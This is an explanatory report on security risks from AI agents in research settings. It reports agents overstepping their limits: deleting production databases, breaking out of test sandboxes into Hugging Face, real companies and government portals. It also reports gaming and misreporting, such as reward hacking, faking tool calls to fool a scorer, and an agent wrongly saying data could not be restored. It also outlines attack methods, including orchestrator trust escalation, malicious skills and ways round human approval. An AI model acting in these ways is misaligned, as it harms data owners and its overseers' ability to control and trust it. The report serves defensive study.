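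GitHub later disabled 73 Microsoft repositories because of Miasma. Security Affairs' *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* quotes a suspicion that the attackers had kept at least some of the credentials they held in May. On 9 June, somebody published what they claimed was the worm's complete code, and the security vendor Dataminr reported that it targeted 15 AI coding agents.

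Both worms would have done damage without agents, since developers install infected packages too. Agents add to the risk because they install software quickly, often with nobody reading the package's page first, and because their settings give malware another way to survive a clean-up. An agent can also be the source of the malware, as when a Claude model published a malicious package during a test. On the cluster, the materials scientist's home directory is available on every node, so an altered settings file there would remain after the package was deleted and could take effect wherever she started her agent.

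### Delegation between agents

Larger systems divide a job among several agents. An orchestrator plans the work, passes parts of it to other agents and combines their results. Suppose the materials scientist replaces her agent with three. A literature agent searches the web but cannot open the group's files, and a data agent can open the files but has no internet access. The orchestrator can do neither and only exchanges messages with the other two. No single agent meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, but the system as a whole still does.

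1. A hostile preprint takes control of the literature agent.
2. The literature agent reports to the orchestrator that it needs the group's unpublished values to check a published table, and adds that the scientist has approved this.
3. The orchestrator has no record of an approval but accepts the claim, and requests the values from the data agent.
4. The data agent sees a normal request from the orchestrator and supplies them.
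5. The orchestrator passes the values to the literature agent, which sends them to the attacker.

The attacker needed to reach only one agent, which could not open the group's files itself. Microsoft calls steps 2 and 3 inter-agent trust escalation. A compromised agent claims a false identity or greater permissions, and the orchestrator does not verify the claim. The orchestrator becomes a confused deputy, as the single agent did earlier, but the misleading request now comes from inside the system.

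Bryan and colleagues describe several variations. In one, an attacker adds an agent with the same name as an existing security agent and receives the work meant for it. In another, ten planted agents vote the same way in a system that decides by consensus, and swing every decision. An attacker can also arrange for a jailbreak, text that gets a model past its guardrails, to appear in full only in the output of the next-to-last agent, so that a filter on the system's input would not detect it.

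These are all scenarios, and there is less evidence for attacks between agents than for attacks through tools, memory or plug-ins. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 284 published attacks, classifies 18 as attacks between agents and 70 as attacks through tools, though these counts reflect what researchers chose to study, not how often attackers strike. Real cases may also be easy to miss. The data agent's trajectory would show a valid request from the orchestrator, and the literature agent's would show a query to a website. An investigator would need all three trajectories, aligned in time, to see the theft.

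### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal assistant created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It spread very quickly in early 2026. People run it on their own machines and talk to it through messaging services such as WhatsApp. According to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*, it can reach the file system, the shell, email, calendars, the web and thousands of other applications through MCP. Users extend it with "skills", add-ons from a public marketplace called ClawHub.

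TechTarget reports that many of the agent's installations kept the keys to all these services in unencrypted configuration files. Anyone who could read those files could use the accounts. The agent also acted with every permission its user had granted, however small the task.

A flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-25253, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, let an attacker craft a link that silently stole the user's authentication token and, with it, control of OpenClaw's gateway. The theft was more serious than it might have been in a simpler program because it gave the attacker access to the shell, the files and the stored keys. The developers released a patch. Microsoft cites an audit shortly after the launch that found 512 vulnerabilities in all.

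Attackers got in through the marketplace without needing any such flaw. In February 2026, researchers at the security firm Koi Security identified 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, about 12% of the skills listed, many of them posing as productivity or cryptocurrency tools. The skills installed malware that stole passwords and login keys. The number found more than doubled within 15 days as the researchers kept scanning. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account had been able to publish a skill without code review. OpenClaw has since introduced security scanning of skills, which should catch known malware more readily than a hostile sentence in a skill's instructions.

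In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the security concerns as "pretty classic" ones, such as giving a program more authority than its user realises. Unlike a normal app, Goldman explains, OpenClaw decides by itself when to use a skill and how to combine it with others, so a small mistake in permissions can grow.

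Figures for its adoption measure different things. Microsoft reports over 336,000 stars on GitHub, but a star is a bookmark and may indicate only curiosity. Bitsight, a security-ratings firm, counted installations reachable from the public internet and found 679 on 27 January and 31,674 on 8 February, a 47-fold increase. These counts exclude installations behind a firewall, and a reachable installation is not necessarily compromised. Microsoft also reports that more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and other credentials within the first week.

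### Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures

Bryan and colleagues wrote their 2025 taxonomy to give developers and testers a common list of what can go wrong with agents. Microsoft based it on tests of its own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers. It sorts 27 failure modes by whether they affect security or safety and by whether they are new to agents. Security failures damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures harm users or society, for example when an agent serves one group worse than another. "Novel" failures occur only in agents, and "existing" ones also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents.

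The June 2026 version added seven modes. The examples in the last column apply them to the hypothetical cluster.

| Added failure mode | How it works | Example on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply-chain compromise | An outside plug-in, prompt template or tool definition brings in instructions that alter behaviour | A shared template for simulations tells agents to copy results elsewhere |
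| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to serve the task redirect the agent's aim | The agent still compares materials, but in a way that favours one supplier |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims an identity or permission it lacks | The literature agent claims the scientist's approval |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that operates a screen picks up text or images that people overlook | A journal's page has instructions in type too small to read |
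| Session context contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, none of which is alarming alone | A false reference value leads the agent to discard good data |
| MCP and plug-in abuse | An attacker exploits the protocol's trust, for instance by making one server override another | The unit converter changes how the agent uses its file tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | A file asks which commands run without approval, and the agent adds a list |

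The categories overlap. The unit converter could count as a supply-chain compromise or as plug-in abuse, depending on whether the investigator cares more about how it arrived or what it did. Two organisations using the same taxonomy could therefore file the same incident under different headings.

In an interview for *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (2025), Pete Bryan, who led the first version, named four failure modes as the most immediate challenges: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and bypass of the human in the loop, the person who approves an agent's actions. A year of red teaming, in which Microsoft's testers attacked deployed agents as an adversary would, confirmed three of the four.

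The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than they exploited any other failure. Microsoft describes three ways they did this. They wore users down with requests until the users approved without reading. They exploited systems that let the model decide whether to ask for approval, since the model sometimes does not ask. They also split a harmful action into steps that seemed too small to be worth reviewing. In several tests, a single outside input led to serious results, such as data theft, with no human involvement after the user started the agent.

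Indirect injection remained the most reliable way to get in, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning. The fourth prediction is harder to score. Microsoft concluded that "agent compromise" was too broad a category because it did not separate how an attacker gets control of an agent from what the attacker then makes it pursue. Microsoft added goal hijacking for the second.

The testers also found failures that the first version had not listed separately. Session context contamination worked well and was hard to detect because most systems did not analyse behaviour across a whole session. Capability disclosure made many of the most damaging attacks possible, and the testers could often obtain it just by asking the agent how it worked.

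These results include no success rates or test counts, only phrases such as "very high frequency". They also come from skilled attackers working for the company that wrote the predictions. The results are good evidence that the attacks work on deployed agents, but weak evidence of how often criminals use these attacks.

The three confirmed predictions were all listed as "existing" failures in 2025. The six "novel" security failures all concerned systems of several agents, but the main patterns Microsoft reports from its red teaming include no attack that depends on one agent deceiving another. Those attacks may have failed, or the testers may have had few systems with several agents to attack. Microsoft says the year's findings falsified some predictions but doesn't name them in its announcement, so other organisations can't tell which tests they could safely drop.

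## What has gone wrong when nobody attacked the agent?

Agents have also done serious damage while working on tasks their operators gave them, with no hostile text or planted package involved. Some were in everyday use. Others were being tested on their hacking ability and attacked real organisations instead of simulated ones.

### Deleted databases

Replit lets people write and host software in a browser. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his approval, but it ran commands that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. Lemkin noticed the loss himself, and the agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and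 said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had a similar accident in 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent (the Cursor editor running a Claude model) was fixing a problem in a test environment when it deleted the company's production database, along with the backups stored beside it, in a single API call to the hosting provider. The agent had found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS used the token to manage web domains, but it also gave permission to delete storage.

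Neither deletion required any skill. In Replit's case, only an instruction in the conversation protected the live data from the agent. In PocketOS's case, the agent had access to a credential that allowed much more than its owner realised. Both agents later produced apologetic explanations, which the press quoted widely. The model generates such explanations afterwards from the conversation, when somebody asks for them, so they are weaker evidence of the cause than the trajectory.

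### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies publish AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that serve real users. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents taking offensive action without authorisation.

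The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exercises. In each exercise, the agent must exploit a named vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", data that proves the attack worked. The agents were told that they would fail if they got the flag any other way. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most the models could do. The agents ran in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted inside its research network.

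OpenAI tested several models. About 95% of the agents in the attack used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

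The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package store, where each could see traces of what the others had fetched. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another there. They also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. Over the next two days they took over a test application that a customer of the cloud provider Modal had left open, and found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published.

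On 11 July, agents uploaded datasets to Hugging Face that made its servers disclose internal secrets and later run commands. According to OpenAI's report, the agents went from running their first command on one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging.

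METR gives the best account of the scale. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

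### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous agent system but does not identify the model or the operator. The company thought that somebody might be using a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an unrestricted open model. The escaped test looked like a criminal attack to Hugging Face, which reported it to law enforcement.

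OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It found the connection on 20 July, after an alert about separate activity by its agents, which had moved on to OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained control of a computing cluster there. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and they disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

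OpenAI missed or did not act on several earlier chances to stop the tests, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out. The technical report gives the details.

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet during training and used an earlier message board | An internal team observed both |
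| 27 June | Probed the research network for open services, which set off an alert | Traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package store, over which they had gained administrator control | Took the store offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaw |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way out within about a day | Had restarted the cyber tests on 7 July with a rebuilt store |

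OpenAI acknowledges that the incident response leaders did not grasp the significance of the message board in early July. They treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. The agents still had the same tasks and still tended to look for a way around them, and the rebuilt store had other flaws.

The agents did less harm than their access might suggest. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or datasets. The company later reported, in a timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym. Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and work around the clock to find out what had happened. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, believes OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's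 *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier asks why prosecutors have not charged OpenAI under US computer-crime law, and compares the incident with the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

### What the agents were looking for

The developers of the ExploitGym benchmark estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are unintentionally impossible, because the named vulnerability does not allow an attacker to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

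METR reconstructed what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts, which include the models' chain of thought (the reasoning text a model generates before it acts).

1. An agent with an impossible exercise asked other agents for help on the board.
2. Within hours, agents worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any exercise. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint review, gives the time as four hours.
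3. They held the flags back. From the published paper on ExploitGym, they inferred that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in this way.
4. Hundreds of agents then looked for a general way to fool the scorer. They tried to substitute easier targets, to alter their own logs and to find out how the scoring program worked.
5. Some went to Hugging Face for records of earlier runs on similar benchmarks, which might contain clues about the scorer.

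The inference at step 3 was wrong. METR believes OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first night and received full marks. Instead, they spent the following days attacking other organisations' computers to get past the check they had inferred.

According to METR, the agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, but joined because it would help the group's research into cheating. Some risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the others. One agent gave work to hundreds of others and made about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. A possible explanation is that OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and the habit carried over to an unofficial channel. METR did not investigate this, but OpenAI reached the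 same conclusion in its own review.

### Where the accounts disagree

Hugging Face concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR thinks learning how the scorer worked was the stronger motive, since many of the agents had already concluded that their exercises had no solution. The five datasets do not show which motive was stronger, because a record of somebody else's test run could contain both answers and clues about scoring.

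METR had better evidence on this point than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face could see what the agents did, from its own systems and from logs it recovered from the Modal customer's application, but it did not have their reasoning. But METR's transcripts were too long for three people to read in six days, so METR delegated most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR caught it making errors and found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

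The difference affects the remedy. If agents are trying to get the solutions, testers can hide them better. If agents are trying to fool a scorer because they cannot do the exercise, hiding the solutions will not help much, and testers should remove impossible exercises or let agents report, without penalty, that an exercise is impossible.

A second disagreement concerns the records. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked a tool call, so that the transcript shows one command while the computer ran another. These were small, obvious tests, and the transcripts show the agents preparing them. Both statements could be true if OpenAI means that no agent managed to change a record after it was made. But an investigator who relies on a trajectory also needs to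 know that the commands in it ran. The agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and showed little interest in deceiving people, but a false entry also misleads people who read the transcript.

The accounts also differ in smaller ways because each organisation could see different parts of the incident. Hugging Face's timeline begins on 9 July and covers about 17,600 actions, many of them on the application the agents used as a base. OpenAI dates the compromise itself from 11 July. Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent", although hundreds were involved. METR says that one agent found two working Hugging Face logins on 10 July, while OpenAI says that the agent found 14.

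METR's review was independent only within limits. OpenAI chose the dates the review covered, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The review also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that, when choosing its wording, it considered whether companies would invite outside investigators again.

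### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic did not notice the intrusions at the time, and the two organisations it had reached by publication had not detected them either.

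The models were doing "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to find a secret, the "flag", on another machine in a fictional network. Irregular, an outside company, provided the test environment. Anthropic's prompt told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag. As in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards that accompany the public models were off, although the models had received their usual safety training.

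| Model | What it did | Harm | When it found signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name | Extracted credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | Recognised the system as real in all four runs and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published a malicious software package under a name that appeared in the fictional company's instructions | The package ran on 15 outside systems; the model took credentials from a security company and used them to go further | Reasoned that the internet it saw was part of the simulation |
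| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 addresses after failing to reach its target, and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The Mythos 5 run is the hardest to explain as a simple misunderstanding. Early on, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then found reasons to think the internet was fake, including that the computers gave the year as 2026. It needed an email address to open an account at the package registry, so it looked for a phone number to sign up for email and tried to obtain money to pay for the number, before finding an email provider that required neither. Anthropic accepts that this fell short of good behaviour whatever the model believed about its surroundings. The registry's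 security systems removed the package after about an hour.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found breaches in six of them, or about 4.3 per 100,000. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. The true uncertainty is greater because four of the six runs used the same exercise and hit the same company.

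The figure shows that breaches were rare in these tests, and that rare events still happen over 141,006 runs. It is weak evidence of how a model behaves once it has a reason to leave its test environment, because in most runs the model may never have come across a real system that resembled its target. Anthropic does not report how many runs offered such an opportunity, but if only 1,000 did, the six breaches would amount to 0.6% of them, about 140 times the headline rate. The count also leaves out any run in which a model went online without permission but did not break into anything. It counts each run with a breach once regardless of the harm done, although the single Mythos 5 run reached 15 systems.

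### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a much higher rate from its own cyber tests. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off.

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. The two rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the models were, because the Institute counted any unsanctioned action online, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, and every agent in the Institute's tests had an open internet connection. The Institute's rate is also imprecise because there were so few runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 14%. Still, the result shows that agents can exceed their permissions even when they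 have internet access from the start and don't have to break out of anything.

### Misconfiguration, training or capability?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a mismatch between what a model pursues and what its developers want. It has a good case, because the connection was open by mistake, the prompt was false, and the models used only basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. If somebody had checked the network beforehand, none of the three organisations would have been harmed. The database deletions fit the same explanation, because in each case a person had left the agent able to delete live data.

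Misconfiguration explains less of what Opus 4.7 did. In all four runs, it recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. A human tester who reached a stranger's database would be expected to stop and ask, even if the instructions were wrong. Anthropic plans an outside review of these cases by METR, which may show whether Anthropic's own interpretation was too lenient.

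The explanation is weaker still for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's staff made mistakes, including shared credentials, impossible exercises and alerts they did not follow up. But the agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get out, and they did so again within days of a repair. OpenAI says that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

OpenAI's best evidence for the role of training comes from its search of old training records. Models learn partly by reinforcement. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model finds an unintended way to score well. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied the library and received a good score. In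 another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website didn't let it set one. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time there and was also rewarded.

This kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model, as did cheating in general. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed at about the same rate, but more of them involved serious matters such as sharing data. The timing fits the idea that rewards taught the model to look for ways around an obstacle, but does not prove it. A model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model would find more openings even if its inclinations stayed the same. A better test would be to compare it with a second model trained in the same way but without the faulty rewards, but OpenAI's report describes no such comparison.

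The research model's 95% share of the attack also has more than one possible explanation. Its training for persistence and collaboration is an obvious candidate, since OpenAI describes the model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The share also depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and how long it let them run.

Capability affected how far the agents got. They found new flaws in widely used software and combined them with leaked passwords, and METR judges that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have. But harm did not require such capability, since the Replit agent only had to issue a delete command. Greater capability also does not always make matters worse. The newest of Anthropic's three models was the only one that stopped, although it had already broken into a company by then, and one run is weak evidence.

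One experiment by OpenAI, which the company calls preliminary, separates these explanations better than the incident itself. After the attack, researchers ran ExploitGym again and measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. The model's training and ability were the same in both conditions, so the harness and instructions caused the drop.

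The evidence supports a combination of causes. Staff errors created the openings. Training is the most plausible reason that agents kept looking for openings and used them even after recognising that they should not. The agents' ability then determined whether they got into one weakly protected database or gained administrator access at a large company. A company that corrects only the staff errors is relying on its staff never to make another.

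### How far do the tests resemble ordinary use?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible exercises, persistent models and messages from other agents. The conditions were certainly unusual, since the agents had been told to break into software and ran without the usual filters. Some also had reasoning budgets far larger than those of any OpenAI product, and the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. OpenAI also reports that the system that reviews risky commands in its commercial coding agent would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the check on attacks it already knew about.

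Other features of the incident are much more common. The first signs appeared in May, in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet but could not open the links to the files it needed. It spent a long time looking for another way to get them and tried to get online through the package store. A few days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note in the store for any other agent that might have it.

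The materials scientist's agent could easily end up in the same position. Links to datasets go dead, logins expire, and a simulation may need a file that its author never shared. On a university cluster, the agent also shares storage and package caches with other people's agents. It has no instructions to attack anything and will usually have more safeguards than OpenAI's test agents did, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face is much less likely. But smaller violations are much easier to commit. If the missing file is in another group's folder and somebody has left a working password in a nearby script, the agent may use the password to get the file and report that the job is done.

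## Why are research communities particularly exposed?

Research infrastructure means the shared clusters, data repositories, instruments, networks and login systems that scientists work on. Much of it exists so that people can share data and programs. This makes it common for a missing file, another group's folder and a password in a nearby script to occur together on a university cluster.

### Shared machines and shared logins

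A research cluster has to run programs that its users wrote last week, so its administrators can't restrict it to a list of approved programs, as a company can with an office computer, or treat unfamiliar code as a sign of trouble. When the research agent submits sixty jobs of new code, the scheduler handles them like any other user's jobs.

The users also depend on one another's care. The materials scientist could supervise her own agent perfectly and still lose data because of another user's agent. Suppose 3,000 people use the cluster, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per year that an agent running under their account damages other people's files. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such accident in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

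Scientists often hold credentials that work at several institutions. Under a federated login, a university vouches for its members to outside services, so the materials scientist can open a partner's data repository with her university account. For a national supercomputer, she may have an SSH key, a file that lets her log in without a password and may have no expiry date. If the local queue is full, her agent could find the key in her home directory and move the jobs to the supercomputer without being told to. This would be a security incident at the supercomputing centre, but each institution would have only half of the record. The centre's administrators would see a valid login by an authorised user, and her university would see only an outgoing connection. Changing her university password would not help, because the key works until somebody at the centre removes it.

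Research communities are also exposed through the software they use. A company that builds web applications can keep an internal store of reviewed packages, but a computing centre that serves astronomers, linguists and chemists would have to review a far more varied list. Many centres therefore let users install what they need in their own directories. A package that simulates battery materials, for example, may come from a single research group elsewhere, and perhaps nobody at the user's university has read its code.

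Visitors bring tools that the host has not chosen. Suppose a doctoral student joins the group for three months with his own laptop and agent, which he has connected to several MCP servers. The host university gives him an account but does not manage his laptop. If a poisoned tool description makes his agent write a note containing malicious instructions into the group's shared folder, the materials scientist's agent may read it long after the student has left.

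Research groups may also have few people who can investigate an incident. In a small department, one administrator may look after the machines, accounts and backups as well as security. To find out why an agent uploaded a folder, that person might have to read several hundred tool calls and ask another institution for its logs. Even Hugging Face had to work around the clock after its intrusion.

### Attempts on public data services

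Statistical agencies, libraries and archives run data portals so that anyone can download data, often with a program, so operators can't treat a request as hostile just because it is automated. In September 2026, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to break into several such services while looking for ordinary data.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of urlquery, a free service that opens a web address in its own browser so that users can check whether the page is dangerous. Agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access. In the earliest clear case, from 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics first requested them directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally packed a custom program into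 a web address.

By late May, some agents were testing sites for security flaws when ordinary requests failed. They tried SQL injection and path traversal, which alters the file path in a request to point outside the public folder. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, a second Transluce report (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added two government services to the original three. The table also draws on Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* for what the agents were trying to get from the original three.

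| Data service | Date in 2026 | What the agents wanted | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | Sent seven probes for flaws | No sign of success |
| Data USA, a portal for US government data | 28 May | Education data | Sent 12 requests with attempted exploits | No sign of success |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905–1911 | Included attack code in 13 of 899 requests | Apparently failed |
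| US Department of Education, civil rights data | 17 June | School statistics | Made over 200,000 requests, including an attempted SQL injection | Failed |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Pharmaceutical data | Met a firewall, then took the file from a server meant for testing | Obtained a public file by avoiding the site's anti-bot controls |

Cable and colleagues found no sign that these attempts exposed non-public data, but they could see only part of the activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) gives one reason. On 14 June, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with urlquery, which lets account holders keep their requests private.

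The evidence about who ran the agents is stronger for some sites than for others. Cable and colleagues link the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own. They make no such direct link for the New Mexico library and do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. On the US education site, more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Nearly all of those requests fitted one question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web research: which of four southern states had the most school counsellors per student reported as a victim of race-related harassment or bullying?

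Web-research questions of this kind test whether a model can find an obscure fact, and libraries, archives and statistical agencies hold many of them. That may be why agents on these tasks ended up at their sites so often. A social scientist could easily give her own agent such a task. The traffic can burden a site even when no attack succeeds. The requests to the Department of Education averaged more than two per second over the day. The department told reporters it had seen no impact on its services, but a small archive might have less capacity to spare.

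*Prioritizing Safeguarding Over Autonomy* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already described agents that cannot tell whether a task is possible and keep trying new strategies. The paper lists this as a waste of resources, but if an agent has internet access and some hacking ability, one of those strategies may be an attack.

Agents from developers other than OpenAI have behaved similarly. Transluce's *Research* page lists a volunteer investigation, published in October 2026, in which MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during benchmark runs. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

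### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The service hosts totals for health spending and drug subsidies, and its typical users are researchers and academics, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The agent, an internal model running without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, was tasked with finding how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says in the transcript of his *Press conference* (2026) that the model met repeated blocks and then found a way around them. He dates the access to 18 June, which was early on 19 June in Canberra.

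Services Australia, the government agency that owns the portal, received its first notice 83 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the access by 12 August, after a review that covered billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's mailbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

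OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That took at least 29 days, while Services Australia took five to confirm the flaw after receiving the email. But the longest part of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI had recorded the access. Services Australia had not detected the access, and the government has asked a task force to find out why.

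OpenAI's account of what the model accessed also changed. The September email reported that the model could run commands on the server without an account or password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. The email said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of that statement, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, but still reports no access to individual patient records.

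The change matters because an owner who relied on the email had less reason to replace passwords or look for further intrusions. OpenAI may have used "credentials" more narrowly in September, to mean users' passwords and not keys in the portal's own settings, but Services Australia could not have known that from the email.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since made it public. The government still closed the portal and moved the data, so the researchers who used the portal had to go elsewhere.

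OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies. Marles at first described the activity as "entirely normal", but that is hard to accept for at least two of them given the company's later statement. Agents found an exposed access key and used it to query the Victorian health department's reporting system. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, they tried and failed to bypass access controls. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model made requests through a public mapping tool and received operational logs and the website's settings.

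OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information in the Victorian system should have been accessible. That uncertainty is a weakness of open portals in general. An owner may rely on an obscure address or a key buried in a web page to signal that some material isn't meant for visitors. A human researcher might respect the signal or never notice the key, but an agent looking for a number may use the key to get it.

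IT-Online reports that OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in the research environments involved and now supplies web pages from stored copies. This should protect data owners from those tests, but not from agents that other companies or individual scientists run.

### Research institutions as operators

Any university whose staff use agents could end up in OpenAI's position. If the materials scientist's agent broke into a partner's repository, the partner would complain to her university, which might know less about the agent than OpenAI knew about its own.

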